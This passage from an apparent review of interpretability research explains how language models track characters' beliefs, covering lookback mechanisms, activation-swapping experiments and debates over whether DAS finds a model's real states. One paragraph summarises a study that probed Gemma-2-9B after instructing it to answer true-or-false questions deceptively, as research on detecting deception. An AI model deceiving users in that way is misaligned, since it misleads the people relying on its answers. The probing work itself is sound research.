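| Condition | Ablation | Patching a whole activation | Swapping a subspace found by DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Changing the state changes the answer | Yes, but backups can hide an effect | Yes | Yes |
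| 2. The answer fits the new content | No, as a blank value has no such content | Partly, as the activation may carry several variables | Yes, if the stories separate the variables |
| 3. The story's evidence reaches the answer through the state | No | Yes, by changing the story and holding the state fixed | Yes, in the same way |
| 4. The state does this work in unaltered runs | Partly | Partly | Weakly, because of the search |
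| 5. Other answers stay the same | Poorly, as removal affects everything the component does | Poorly, as everything in the activation changes | Yes, with questions about other characters and the facts |
| 6. The same state drives several kinds of answer | Partly, with further questions | Yes, with further questions | Yes, by training on one kind of question and testing on another |

No method automatically satisfies conditions 5 and 6. For example, swapping activations in a DAS subspace trained only on "Where does Anna think the ball is?" may also change the model's answer about Ben, and researchers won't detect this unless they also ask about him.

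Condition 4 is the hardest to test because a swap combines activations from two different stories. Ablation avoids that mixture and shows whether an ordinary run depends on the component, but it may insert a value that no text produces. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends combining the two methods, which is most useful for this condition. If inserting a subspace's donor value changes the model's answer about where Anna thinks the ball is, and ablating the same subspace leaves the model unable to answer, the swap is much less likely to have worked only by activating a pathway that ordinary runs don't use.

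## How Llama-3-70B keeps track of who believes what

Prakash and colleagues (ICLR 2026) used such swaps to work out how Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer model Meta released in 2024, answers questions about characters' beliefs. They concluded that the model numbers the characters, containers and drinks in a story by order of appearance, then answers by matching the numbers.

### Stories built for swapping

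These experiments need stories that researchers can change one piece at a time, with questions that the model answers reliably. BigToM, the collection with the barista and the swapped milk, was hard to change this way. In one of its stories, someone opens a gate and releases a flood, and the rest of the story makes no sense if the gate stays shut. Prakash and colleagues therefore wrote a new set called CausalToM.

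In the basic version, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model must say what Bob or Carla believes is in the bottle or the cup. Neither character knows what the other did, so Bob believes the bottle contains beer but has no belief about the cup. If the question is about Bob and the cup, the right answer is "unknown". Three other versions state who can observe whom. If Bob can observe Carla, he also believes that the cup contains coffee. The researchers filled in these templates from lists of 103 names, 21 containers and 23 things to put in them.

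The prompt also states that a character forms a belief only by doing something or observing it, and that the model should answer "unknown" if the character has no belief about the container. So the model has to apply a rule given in the prompt, but it doesn't need to have learned beforehand that people believe what they see.

Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 95.7% of the questions correctly when the characters couldn't see each other and 99% when the story said who could see whom. It scored 95.2% and 92.3% on ten further batches of 100 questions, reported in an appendix. Most of the smaller models did much worse. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 35% and 9%, and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 52% and 36%. The OLMo 2 family had led the 41 models in Trott and colleagues' comparison. Only two other models passed 80% in both settings. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 96.2% and 91.2%, and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct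 scored 88.3% and 97.0%. The researchers repeated their main experiments on these two.

Each experiment used 80 pairs of original and donor stories, and the researchers dropped any story the model got wrong. Eighty pairs are enough to detect a strong effect, but even a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 4%.

### Labels and lookbacks

The proposed algorithm starts with ordering labels, which Prakash and colleagues call ordering IDs. An ordering label is a pattern in the activations that marks a word as the first or second of its kind, whatever the word is. Bob, the bottle and the beer each get the label "first", and Carla, the cup and the coffee each get "second". Qin Dai and colleagues found such labels in 2024 in models tracking which box contained what, a task that involves no beliefs.

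The model uses the labels in an operation that the researchers call a lookback. It makes two copies of a label. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier word beside some information that may be useful later, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, travels to a later word. When an attention head at the later position *t* assigns weights to earlier positions, the weight on position *s* is proportional to

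exp(*q*<sub>*t*</sub> · *k*<sub>*s*</sub> / √*d*)

Here *q*<sub>*t*</sub> and *k*<sub>*s*</sub> are each a list of *d* numbers, which the head computes from the activations at *t* and *s* respectively. If *t* holds the pointer and *s* holds the matching address, the product is large, so the head puts most of its weight on *s* and copies the payload from there.

Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The algorithm has four steps:

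1. While the model reads the story, it copies the labels of the character and the container to the drink. "Beer" now carries the pair (first, first) and "coffee" carries (second, second), and each drink also has a label of its own.
2. When the model reads the question, it collects the labels of Carla and the cup and moves the pair (second, second) to the last token.
3. In the binding lookback, attention matches this pair to the one at "coffee" and retrieves the drink's label, "second". It does not yet retrieve the word.
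4. In the answer lookback, the label "second" becomes a pointer. Attention matches it to the drink with that label and retrieves "coffee".

Programmers would call this a pointer to a pointer. It suits a model that processes the story before any question, because the labels let the model store everything in an orderly way and retrieve only what the question requires.

If the question is about Bob and the cup, the pair is (first, second), which matches neither drink, so the model should answer "unknown". The published pseudocode has no line for this case, which makes the account less complete for questions whose answer is "unknown" than for those whose answer is a drink.

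### Moving a pointer instead of a word

The most informative experiment tested the last two steps. In the original story, Bob fills the bottle with beer, Carla fills the cup with coffee, and the model correctly answers that Carla believes the cup contains coffee. In the donor story, Carla first fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with water. The correct answer to the same question is now "tea". The researchers replaced the activation at the last token of the original story with the one from the donor story, one layer at a time.

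When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because by then the activation at the last token holds the answer itself. Between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer" in nearly every case, although neither unaltered run gives that answer. The correct drink in the donor story was the first one mentioned, and the first drink mentioned in the original story is beer. The activation must have carried something equivalent to "first", which the rest of the original run then converted into a word.

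Other explanations predict different answers. If the activation had encoded the word "tea", the model would have answered "tea". If it had encoded the names in the question, the answer would have stayed "coffee", since both questions were about Carla and the cup. Damage to the original answer doesn't explain the result well either, because a model that had merely lost "coffee" could have answered "unknown", which its instructions allowed.

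The researchers then narrowed down which part of the activation was responsible. They recorded 500 activations, computed the main directions along which these varied, and trained a filter to choose which directions to swap, with a penalty for each one it chose. Swapping 20 of the 8,192 dimensions was enough to move the pointer, and swapping 33 was enough to move the answer.

So for much of the computation, the last-token state that determines the answer stands for something like "the second drink" rather than for coffee, and which drink is second depends on the story. The state could also stand for "the second event". In every CausalToM story the first character fills the first container with the first drink, so a label for the drink and a label for the whole event would give the same results.

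### Where the labels come from

Two further swaps tested the binding lookback. For the first, Prakash and colleagues used a donor story with the same two sentences in reverse order, so that Carla and her coffee came before Bob and his beer. They replaced the activation of each drink word in the original story with the activation of the same word in the donor. The word "beer" stayed the same but now carried the labels for coming second. The question still led the model to look for the pair (second, second), which was now at "beer". The model answered "beer" when they made the swap between layers 33 and 38. If the activations had carried only the words, the answer would have stayed "coffee".

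According to the algorithm, this swap should keep working until about layer 52, because "beer" would still carry the label that the answer lookback searches for. But the researchers found the strongest agreement only up to layer 38. Either the model no longer relies on the label at that position, or the account is incomplete.

The other swap changed the labels at their source, the names and containers in the story. The donor story again had Carla and the cup first, with new drinks. The researchers inserted its activations for the names and containers but froze the activations at "beer" and "coffee" at their original values, so the new labels could reach the question but not the drinks. When the swap came between layers 20 and 34, the model looked up (first, first), found it at "beer", and gave that answer. Without the freeze, the new labels also reached the drinks, so the pointer and the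 address matched again and the swap didn't reliably change the answer, as the algorithm predicts.

They also changed a character's label without changing the container's. When a question asks about a container that the character never touched, the two labels differ and the model answers "unknown". Changing the character's label to match the container's made the model name the drink. Changing the container's label had a similar effect. The model therefore uses the two labels separately, which it could not do with a single label for the whole sentence.

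### How sight changes the answer

Prakash and colleagues propose that the model uses a third operation, the visibility lookback, when a story says that one character can observe another. In this operation, the model forms a marker at the sentence about who can observe whom, leaves one copy there as an address, and sends another to the question as a pointer.

In an example from *LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks*, by Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, Karen fills a flute with soda and Max fills a jar with coffee, and neither can observe the other. When asked what Karen believes the jar contains, the model answers "unknown". The researchers then replace the activations over the visibility sentences with those from a donor story about tea and water, in which the first character can observe the second. Under the algorithm, the model should now answer "coffee". The donor story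 doesn't mention coffee, so the inserted activations can only have supplied the fact that one character can observe the other.

Swapping the activations at the visibility sentences produced the predicted change between layers 10 and 23. Swapping only those at the words of the question and answer worked after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither swap worked alone, but doing both together did. According to the researchers, a single swap fails in these layers because it changes either the address at the visibility sentences or the pointer in the question, so the pointer no longer leads attention to the address.

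The combined swap's success is not very surprising, because attention reaches only backwards and the swap therefore replaces every activation that can contain information from the visibility sentences. The gap is better evidence for a lookback. A mismatch would produce this gap, but so might an ordinary transfer of information that took several layers, because each swap during those layers would replace only part of the information.

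The payload of this lookback is also uncertain. To find out what it depends on, the researchers blocked attention from the second visibility sentence to earlier sentences, then restored it one layer at a time. Blocking attention to either the sentence about the observed character's action or the first visibility sentence reduced the share of correct predictions. The share stayed low after layer 15, by which point the characters' labels should have been in place. The researchers speculate that the payload is the observed character's label, which would let the model look up what that character did. The experiment shows that the model's predictions depend on information from both sentences, but it doesn't identify that information. The account is least certain at the step where seeing an event changes what a character believes.

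### Other models, other stories, longer lists

Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave the same pattern of results, again with 80 pairs per experiment. In these two models the researchers swapped only whole activations, because finding the smaller subspaces would have taken too much computing power. The replication matters because Qwen comes from a different company and is one-fifth the size of Llama-3-70B.

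They also tried parts of the analysis on BigToM with Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The layers were close to those for CausalToM:

| What the researchers swapped | Layers in CausalToM | Layers in BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the last token, moving the pointer | 34–52 | 33–51 |
| Activation at the last token, moving the answer | after 56 | after 59 |
| Visibility sentence only | 10–23 | up to 17 |
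| Question words only | after 31 | after 26 |
| Visibility sentence and question words | from 10 | all |

In one BigToM pair, the right answer was the second of two contents (almond milk) in the original story and the first of two (a thrilling plot) in the donor. Moving the donor's pointer into the original story made the model answer "oat milk", that story's first content. Prakash and colleagues call the BigToM evidence preliminary because they couldn't repeat all of their experiments there. They also found that the directions carrying the pointer at the last token differed significantly between the two sets of stories. The model seems to use the same method in both but store the labels differently.

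The researchers also tested harder stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks. All three models did well on these when the characters couldn't see each other, and Qwen again used the binding and answer lookbacks. None of the models consistently answered correctly when the stories specified who could see whom, so the researchers did not test the visibility lookback on them.

Longer lists require more than ordering labels. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters lists of facts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asked who loved what. Position worked well at the beginning and end of a list, but in the middle of a list of twenty it accounted for only about 20% of the answers of the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B. The models also looked up facts by the name in the question, and they sometimes used a direct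 pointer to the answer word. A description that combined all three methods predicted Gemma's output probabilities with a score of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. A description based on position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than assuming that every answer was equally likely. The "beer" result is therefore good evidence about short stories, but it probably doesn't describe how a model would keep track of twenty people's beliefs.

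### How much of the causal-role requirement it meets

Several swaps changed nearly every answer, so the labels clearly meet the weakest condition, that changing the state changes the answer. The evidence is also strong for the second condition, that the answer changes to the one expected from the new content. The researchers could predict "beer" before the experiment, and under almost any other account of the activation they would have predicted something else. Steering experiments had never produced a result this specific. The three-drink stories provide even stronger evidence, because ruling out one drink still leaves two possible answers.

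The third condition is that the story's evidence reaches the answer through the state. For the labels, the swap with the frozen drinks is close to an ideal test of this, since it changes the cause, blocks one of its two routes, and finds the effect expected from the other. For what a character sees, the evidence is good but less direct. Swapping the visibility sentences on their own stops working after layer 23, and swapping the question words starts working after layer 31, so the information evidently passes from the visibility sentences to the question words. A stricter test would change who can see whom while keeping the last token's pointer at its old value.

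The fourth condition, that the state plays this role in unaltered runs, is harder to judge. The inserted activations all come from real stories, and swapping whole activations involves no search for directions that happen to work. The researchers also found that attention heads in the later layers are well placed to read the directions that carry the pointer. But each swap combines activations from two stories. Apart from blocking attention in the visibility sentences, the researchers did not remove the labels from an ordinary run to test whether the model could still answer correctly.

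There is little evidence on the last two conditions. Each of CausalToM's four questions per story is about what one character believes about one container. None is about what is really in the cup, so the experiments can't show whether a swap would leave the model's representation of the facts unchanged. There are also no questions about what Carla will do, or what she would tell a customer who wanted beer. The directions differ between CausalToM and BigToM, which is also some evidence against the idea that the same state is used to answer several kinds of question.

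The experiments also can't show whether the algorithm explains the model's mistakes, because the researchers left out the questions it got wrong. Llama-3-70B-Instruct made few mistakes, but the three-character stories with visibility would provide many more to study. If the model makes those mistakes because it attaches the wrong label, correcting the label should correct the answer. Harding proposes this kind of test for misrepresentation.

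### Ignorance instead of false belief

The larger limitation is that no character in the CausalToM stories has a false belief about what a container holds. Each container receives one drink, which nobody replaces, so a character either knows what is in it or has no belief about it. This is also true of the versions with visibility sentences and the three-character stories. Whenever the right answer is a drink, that drink is really in the container. A model could therefore answer every question by working out whether the character has access to the facts and, if so, reporting the facts.

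Prakash and colleagues' main experiments cover only partial knowledge, although they describe their results as covering false beliefs too. False beliefs appear only in the BigToM experiments, where a character like the barista may miss a change. The visibility swaps there exchanged activations between stories with true beliefs and stories with false ones, and the model switched to the other content, as predicted. This is evidence that the visibility information helps determine whether the model reports the outdated belief or the current fact. But Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, built the stories so that the first content is also the content from before the change. The experiments therefore can't distinguish a label for "first" from a label for "before the change".

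Ordering labels may not amount to attributing a belief. Even if they do, CausalToM does not show how a model distinguishes a belief from a fact that contradicts it. Steele and colleagues tested this with stories that state both the belief and the fact, like the one about Anna and the red cup.

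## Where belief is separated from reality

Steele and colleagues found that, given the story "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", models keep the two colours apart using two subspaces at different positions in the text. The slot, at the colour word, holds the colour. The router, at the end of the question, selects whether the model answers with the colour Anna believes the cup is or the real one.

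### Stories with two colours

In every story, the model completes an unfinished sentence with a colour. There are three main kinds of story:

- Stated belief: the text says that Anna believes the cup is blue, and the model completes "Anna thinks the cup is".
- Inferred belief: Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna. The model completes "Carol thinks the cup is".
- Belief and fact: Anna believes the cup is blue but it is really red. The model completes "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or just "The cup is".

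The stories about inferred beliefs and about conflicts with fact each name two colours, so a model can't succeed by copying the only colour it has seen. The researchers also randomised the order of the events or sentences, so a model that always repeated the last colour would be right only about half the time. Qwen2.5-3B got 87% of the inferred beliefs right, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on which painter acted last. Three models with 7 billion parameters did well in either order. The researchers therefore made their swaps in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2 families.

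Models trained only to continue text tended to repeat the last colour mentioned when a belief and a fact conflicted. A few solved examples at the start of the prompt largely fixed this. The examples used different verbs and sentence patterns from the test stories, so the models couldn't succeed by imitating their form. The models then gave Anna's colour for 82% to 100% of the questions about her belief, and the real colour for at most 3%.

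### One slot for stated and inferred beliefs

To find the slot, the researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS). If Anna believes the cup is blue in the original story and red in the donor story, swapping the slot should make the model answer "red". They trained one subspace on stated beliefs and another on inferred beliefs, then tried each on the other kind of story. They measured how well a subspace carried over by its transfer score:

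transfer = (*f*<sub>other</sub> − *f*<sub>random</sub>) / (*f*<sub>own</sub> − *f*<sub>random</sub>)

Here *f*<sub>own</sub> is the share of answers that the subspace changes on the kind of story it was trained on, *f*<sub>other</sub> is the share it changes on the other kind, and *f*<sub>random</sub> is the share that a random subspace changes. A score of 0 means the subspace does no better than a random one on the other kind of story, and 1 means it works as well there as on the kind it was trained on.

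In the models trained only to continue text, the scores were between 0.74 and 0.97. The two subspaces each had eight dimensions and overlapped in about three. In the version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions, the subspace for inferred beliefs still controlled stated beliefs well (0.89), but the subspace for stated beliefs controlled inferred ones much less well (0.47). Steele and colleagues suggest that instruction training adds to the part of the representation specific to inference. The instruction-trained OLMo 2 showed no such imbalance, so the explanation may apply only to Qwen.

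Inferred beliefs also depend on what the character saw. When the researchers changed the text so that Carol saw Ben instead of Anna, Qwen2.5-7B switched to the other colour in 99% of the stories, and Mistral-7B and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen did so about as often. When the text stated the belief outright, adding a sentence about who saw what never changed Qwen's answer and changed Mistral's in only 5% of the stories. In a smaller test with GPT-4o-mini, the text stated a character's belief about an object's colour and then described someone repainting the object a different colour. The model gave the new colour 91% of the time if the character saw the repainting, and the old colour 84% of the time if the character didn't.

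These tests changed the text rather than an activation, so they don't establish that the evidence about what Carol saw reaches the answer through the slot. Steele and colleagues think the kind of lookback Prakash and colleagues described retrieves the colour and writes it into the slot, but they have not located that step in the network.

### The slot holds facts too

The subspace that controls answers about both stated and inferred beliefs also controlled answers about the real cup almost as well, which weakens the case that it is a general belief state. Between questions about belief and questions about reality, the transfer score was 0.95 for Qwen2.5-14B, 0.89 for Mistral-7B and 0.87 for OLMo-2-7B. When the stories were about materials instead of colours, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.94. These results also make the overlap between stated and inferred beliefs weaker evidence of a belief state.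 If a model stores every colour in the same directions, a subspace for one kind of belief should work for the other whether or not the model represents belief at all.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe at the colour word could nevertheless tell whether the word came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality, with 100% accuracy in every layer from 1 to 28. This is easy because attention can bring in "believes" or "In reality" from earlier in the same sentence. The swaps show that the directions controlling the reported colour don't distinguish Anna's belief from reality, although someone who relied on the probe alone might conclude that the state at this word represents her belief as opposed to the facts.

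The model may still use the information for another purpose, such as finding Anna's colour word when the question is about her. A mark showing which sentence the word belongs to would help with that. Steele and colleagues claim only that the slot does not select between belief and reality.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured a similar gap for a probe that detects whether a model treats a statement as true. They split the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into thousands of simpler components, called features, and instructed the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. Of the 100 features most important to the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 features important to both the probe and the answer changed 13% of the answers, and removing a larger shared set changed up to 27%.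 Removing 16 features important mainly to the probe changed 6%, while removing random features changed 1%.

### Switching from the facts to Anna's belief

If the slot doesn't distinguish belief from reality, something else must. The researchers looked at the last word of the question. In the original story, Anna believes the cup is blue, it is really red, and the model completes "The cup is" with "red". The donor story might be about someone who believes that a bowl is green. The researchers trained a subspace at the last word and inserted its value from the donor run. The possible results are easy to tell apart because each story has its own colours:

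| What the inserted state carries | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | red |
| The donor story's colour | green |
| An instruction to report the belief | blue |

On all 90 test items in each of the three model families, the model gave the colour that the character in the original story believed, never the donor's colour. The reverse swap worked equally well. A state from a donor story about reality made the model complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with the cup's real colour. As with the "beer" result in Llama-3-70B, neither unaltered run would have produced these answers.

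The routers for belief and reality are also largely separate. Using one router's directions for the other's switch produced at most 28% of the effect, and almost none in Mistral and OLMo 2. Before testing those two families, the researchers had decided to count anything up to 30% as separation. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a router trained on sentences with "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced", so it doesn't depend on one verb.

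Steele and colleagues suggest that the router may correspond to the pointer in Prakash and colleagues' account, which attention matches to an address earlier in the text. But Steele and colleagues changed the activation at the last word, not the matching step inside the attention heads, so they haven't shown that the router and the pointer are the same.

### Removing the router from ordinary runs

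Each of these swaps inserted part of one run into another. To test whether models use the routers in ordinary runs, the researchers removed them by deleting the part of the activation along each router's directions. The table gives the accuracy before and after they removed the router that matched the question.

| Model and question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, what Anna believes | 95.6% | 0.0% |
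| OLMo-2-7B, what is true | 100.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, what Anna believes | 60% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, what is true | 77% | 2% |

Removing the other router, or a random subspace of the same size, had little effect. This is stronger evidence about unaltered runs than Prakash and colleagues had for their ordering labels, because inserting the directions switches the answer and removing the same directions ruins it. The result for OLMo 2 is more convincing than the one for Qwen2.5-7B, which answered only 60% of the belief questions correctly before any intervention and, in another part of the study, met the researchers' accuracy thresholds on just one of five samples of stories.

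The drop to zero is a little odd, however. In Harding's example, removing information about singular and plural left the two options equally likely. If removing the router only deleted the information about whose colour to report, the model should likewise have been undecided between blue and red. Instead, its answers moved towards the colour that the question was not about. For questions about Anna, this could be because models report the facts by default, as they usually do after "The cup is", but that can't explain why answers to questions about the facts moved towards Anna's colour. Setting the router to zero may therefore itself push the model towards the other answer. The experiment still shows that the ordinary answer depends on these directions, but the size of the drop probably overstates how much information they carry.

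*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar separation after disabling attention heads. The paper presents a system of AI agents that designs and runs experiments on other models. In one example, the prompt says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is actually in New Jersey. In Pythia-1B, disabling a single head reduced accuracy on questions about the attributed belief from 86% to 34%, but accuracy on the facts only from 78% to 71%. Disabling a few other heads reduced accuracy on the facts to 21% and raised accuracy on beliefs to 100%.

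This supports the idea that a model can lose the ability to report beliefs while keeping most of its ability to report facts, and vice versa. But a prompt like the one about James contains only his answer, so the model has to recall the true one from its training. The first head might just be copying a place from the text. Steele and colleagues avoided this problem by putting both colours in the story.

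### Which state is about Anna's belief?

Condition 5 requires that researchers be able to change what the model takes Anna to believe without changing its other answers, including what it takes to be true. The slot's directions alone don't allow this, because they control answers about the real cup as well as answers about Anna. In that sense the slot fails the condition. Limiting the change to one position in the text might solve this problem. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), a companion paper on fiction, time and counterfactuals, reports that each slot swap was made at the colour word relevant to the question. Changing the slot only at the word "blue" in Anna's sentence might therefore leave the answer about the real cup unchanged. A direct test would make that change and then ask both questions, but the published scores compare how well a subspace works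 on each kind of question.

The router does better on condition 5, since it switches between the two colours without altering either. But it can't be the whole state for Anna's belief, because it doesn't contain "blue". The natural candidate is the combination of a colour at one word and a state at the question that selects that colour as Anna's. Neither subspace contains a single state with the content "Anna thinks the cup is blue", but a single state isn't obviously necessary to meet the causal-role requirement. A computer that keeps names in one column and colours in another still records what each person said.

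The router failed a further check, in which Steele and colleagues inserted its state into questions that the model was already answering from the character's point of view. This should have made no difference, but it disrupted some answers in the Qwen models. They attribute the disruption to donor states that differ slightly from the model's normal states at such questions. In Mistral the test was uninformative because the score was 0.667, compared with 0.633 for a random subspace. The router therefore meets condition 5 only approximately.

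It is also unclear whether the router selects Anna's belief in particular or whatever somebody believes. The stories that set belief against fact have only one believer each, so either selection would give the same answers. A useful test would add Ben, who thinks the cup is green, and try to switch the model's answer from Anna's colour to his. The nearest evidence comes from nested beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks. In Qwen2.5-14B, these had a separate router from simple beliefs, while in the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B they used the same slot as simple beliefs. Each result comes from a single model, and Steele and colleagues describe the nested router as their least replicated finding.

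### One colour active, the other idle

In the story about Anna, both colours are in the activations over the story whichever question follows, and the router at the end of the question determines which one the model reports. Researchers can switch which colour it reports without changing the story. It therefore makes sense to ask which piece of stored information produced the answer, a question that Ramsey and colleagues held makes no sense for a network like theirs. This is much closer to the common-sense picture of separate beliefs than anything in their 1990 network, even though each subspace is spread over many neurons.

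The result shows that distributed storage is compatible with separate states that can be active or idle, at least for a few facts and beliefs in a short text. It doesn't refute the original argument, which was about long-term memory rather than a story the model has just read.

### From reporting a belief to predicting an action

All of this evidence comes from a few short templates, and the researchers made their swaps in fairly small models. Larger models can be studied too. Prakash and colleagues worked with models of 70 and 405 billion parameters, and *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) applies activation patching to questions about nested beliefs in Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. Steele and colleagues present the slot and the router as causal structure behind a model's answers, but take no position on whether these states count as beliefs. They leave it to philosophers to decide whether the structure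 meets criteria like Herrmann and Levinstein's.

The most important gap is that every answer is a colour, and none of the stories requires the model to predict what Anna will do, such as which cup she will fetch if someone wants a blue one. A state that controls only reports of belief would fall well short of condition 6, which requires the same state to drive several kinds of answer.

Steele and colleagues' companion paper gives some reason to doubt that the prediction would follow the report. They gave Qwen2.5-3B an object's colour and a rule for sorting objects by colour, under which blue and green ones go to Anna and red and brown ones go to Ben. Intervening on a subspace trained to control the reported colour changed every report but none of the sorting decisions. Intervening on a different subspace changed every sorting decision and 32% of the reports. The separation was less clean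 in Falcon3-3B, where intervening on the subspace for reports also changed 49% of the sorting decisions. These stories were about an object's actual colour rather than anyone's belief about it. If beliefs work the same way, researchers could make a model say that Anna thinks the cup is red while it still predicts that she will act as if it were blue.

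## Whether a successful swap finds the model's own state

A swap can change a model's answer from "garage" to "fridge" even if the swapped state plays no role when the model answers without a swap. This is a particular worry with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns an alignment map by training on the same outcome that counts as success. The swap may have activated a pathway that the model doesn't ordinarily use, the alignment map itself may have produced the new answer, or the swap may have put the model into a state that no story produces.

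### A swap through an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how the first of these can happen. A swap along a direction can change the answer only if the two stories' activations differ along that direction and moving an activation along it affects the output. These two properties can come from unrelated sources.

Suppose one component of a model produces just two numbers for the wine story. The first is 1 if David was away and −1 if he watched Marta move the wine, but no later part of the model uses it. The second is 0 in every story, but a negative value would push the model strongly towards "fridge". The model computes its answer elsewhere. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant. In the original story David is away, and in the donor story he watches.

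| What the researchers swap | Resulting activation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | garage |
| The first number | (−1, 0) | garage |
| The second number | (1, 0) | garage |
| Both numbers | (−1, 0) | garage |
| The diagonal direction (1, 1) | (0, −1) | fridge |

The donor activation minus the original is (−2, 0). Its projection onto the diagonal is (−1, −1), and adding that to (1, 0) gives (0, −1). The stories differ only in the first number, but the projection spreads the difference over both, and the model's answer depends on the second. DAS could easily settle on this diagonal, since it searches for any direction whose swap produces "fridge". Swapping the whole activation doesn't change the answer, which is a warning sign.

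Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small, in the task of saying who John gave the milk to. They ran DAS inside a feed-forward block that earlier work had found to contribute little, looking for a direction that carried the order of the names. The numbers inside this block affect the rest of the model only through a matrix that turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions are disconnected. For comparison, they ran DAS on the residual stream just after the block. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in logits. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

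| What the researchers swapped | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, "disconnected" means only that the three attention heads that do most of the name-copying don't use that part. The block's direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and swapping the whole block has the opposite effect. A direction found after replacing the block's weights with random numbers had a stronger effect, so a successful swap there didn't depend on anything the block had learned.

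### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several of the researchers who developed DAS, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The swap in the feed-forward block changed only 4.2% of the model's answers, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. They also object to measuring success by logits, since moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a 50% effect without changing the answer. That is true, but GPT-2's preference for the right name started at about 33 to 1. Cutting the logit difference by 46.7% brings it down to roughly 6 to 1, which is a substantial effect for one direction in one block.

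Wu and colleagues' main technical argument uses a toy network from the original paper. For an input *x*, the network's three hidden numbers are (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The third number therefore carries the input to the output. With an original input of 1 and a donor input of 5, swapping the third number gives the correct output, 5. But when they remove the part of this direction that the output ignores, the swap gives only 1.8. This test makes even the direction that everyone considers faithful look like an illusion.

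The figure of 1.8 depends on the direction's length. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and the original paper's code then rescales it to length 1, but Wu and colleagues didn't. Rescaling removes the discrepancy, rather than enlarging it as they say, because the swap along the rescaled direction gives exactly 5. The rescaled test also gives 5 for the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory, so it can't separate the two directions in this network. Wu and colleagues are therefore right to distrust the test there, though not for the reason they give.

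They also argue that these directions are not illusory. Activations naturally vary in ways that later components ignore, and a real representation may include some of that variation. In the two-number example, one could say that the component has two states that track whether David was away, one along (1, 1) and one along (1, −1), and that their effects on the model always cancel. The swap changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, because most feed-forward blocks between two communicating components would have to contain similar pairs, whatever the blocks had learned.

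This disagreement doesn't affect the causal-role requirement, because neither a dormant state nor one whose effect is always cancelled helps produce the model's ordinary answer. Someone who only wants to control the model can still use the direction.

Both groups found a direction in the residual stream of GPT-2 Small that changed at least 70% of the answers. Makelov and colleagues recommend working there, because everything that earlier layers contribute at a word position passes through it. They found no direction there that every later component ignores. This strengthens the evidence from the Llama-3-70B experiments, in which Prakash and colleagues first swapped whole activations in the residual stream. A whole donor activation has the usual value along any dormant direction, so the answer "beer" can't have come from activating one. Steele and colleagues found their slot and router with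 DAS, so those results are more open to the objection that the swap activated a dormant direction.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

DAS uses linear alignment maps, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows far more complicated ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on complexity, a match means almost nothing. Their theorem has five assumptions:

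1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm to fit inside it.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task can be mapped onto the network so that every interchange intervention gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

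The second and third assumptions explain how this is possible. Each activation contains all the information in the input, so a complicated enough map can calculate any variable from it. Each answer also has an activation that produces it, so after a swap the map can supply one that gives the predicted answer. For the wine story, such a map could work out David's belief from the text and then insert an activation that makes the model say "fridge", even if the model had no state for David's belief.

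Sutter and colleagues then tried this in practice, using small reversible neural networks as maps. They tested the name-completion task on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With the most complex maps, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) reached 100% in models of every size before training, when their weights were still random. The researchers could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models, which never learned the task. In a smaller network that compared pairs of objects, the most complex map reached over 80% before training, where guessing gives about 50%. These results go beyond the theorem, because its fifth assumption is that the network solves the task, and an untrained network doesn't.

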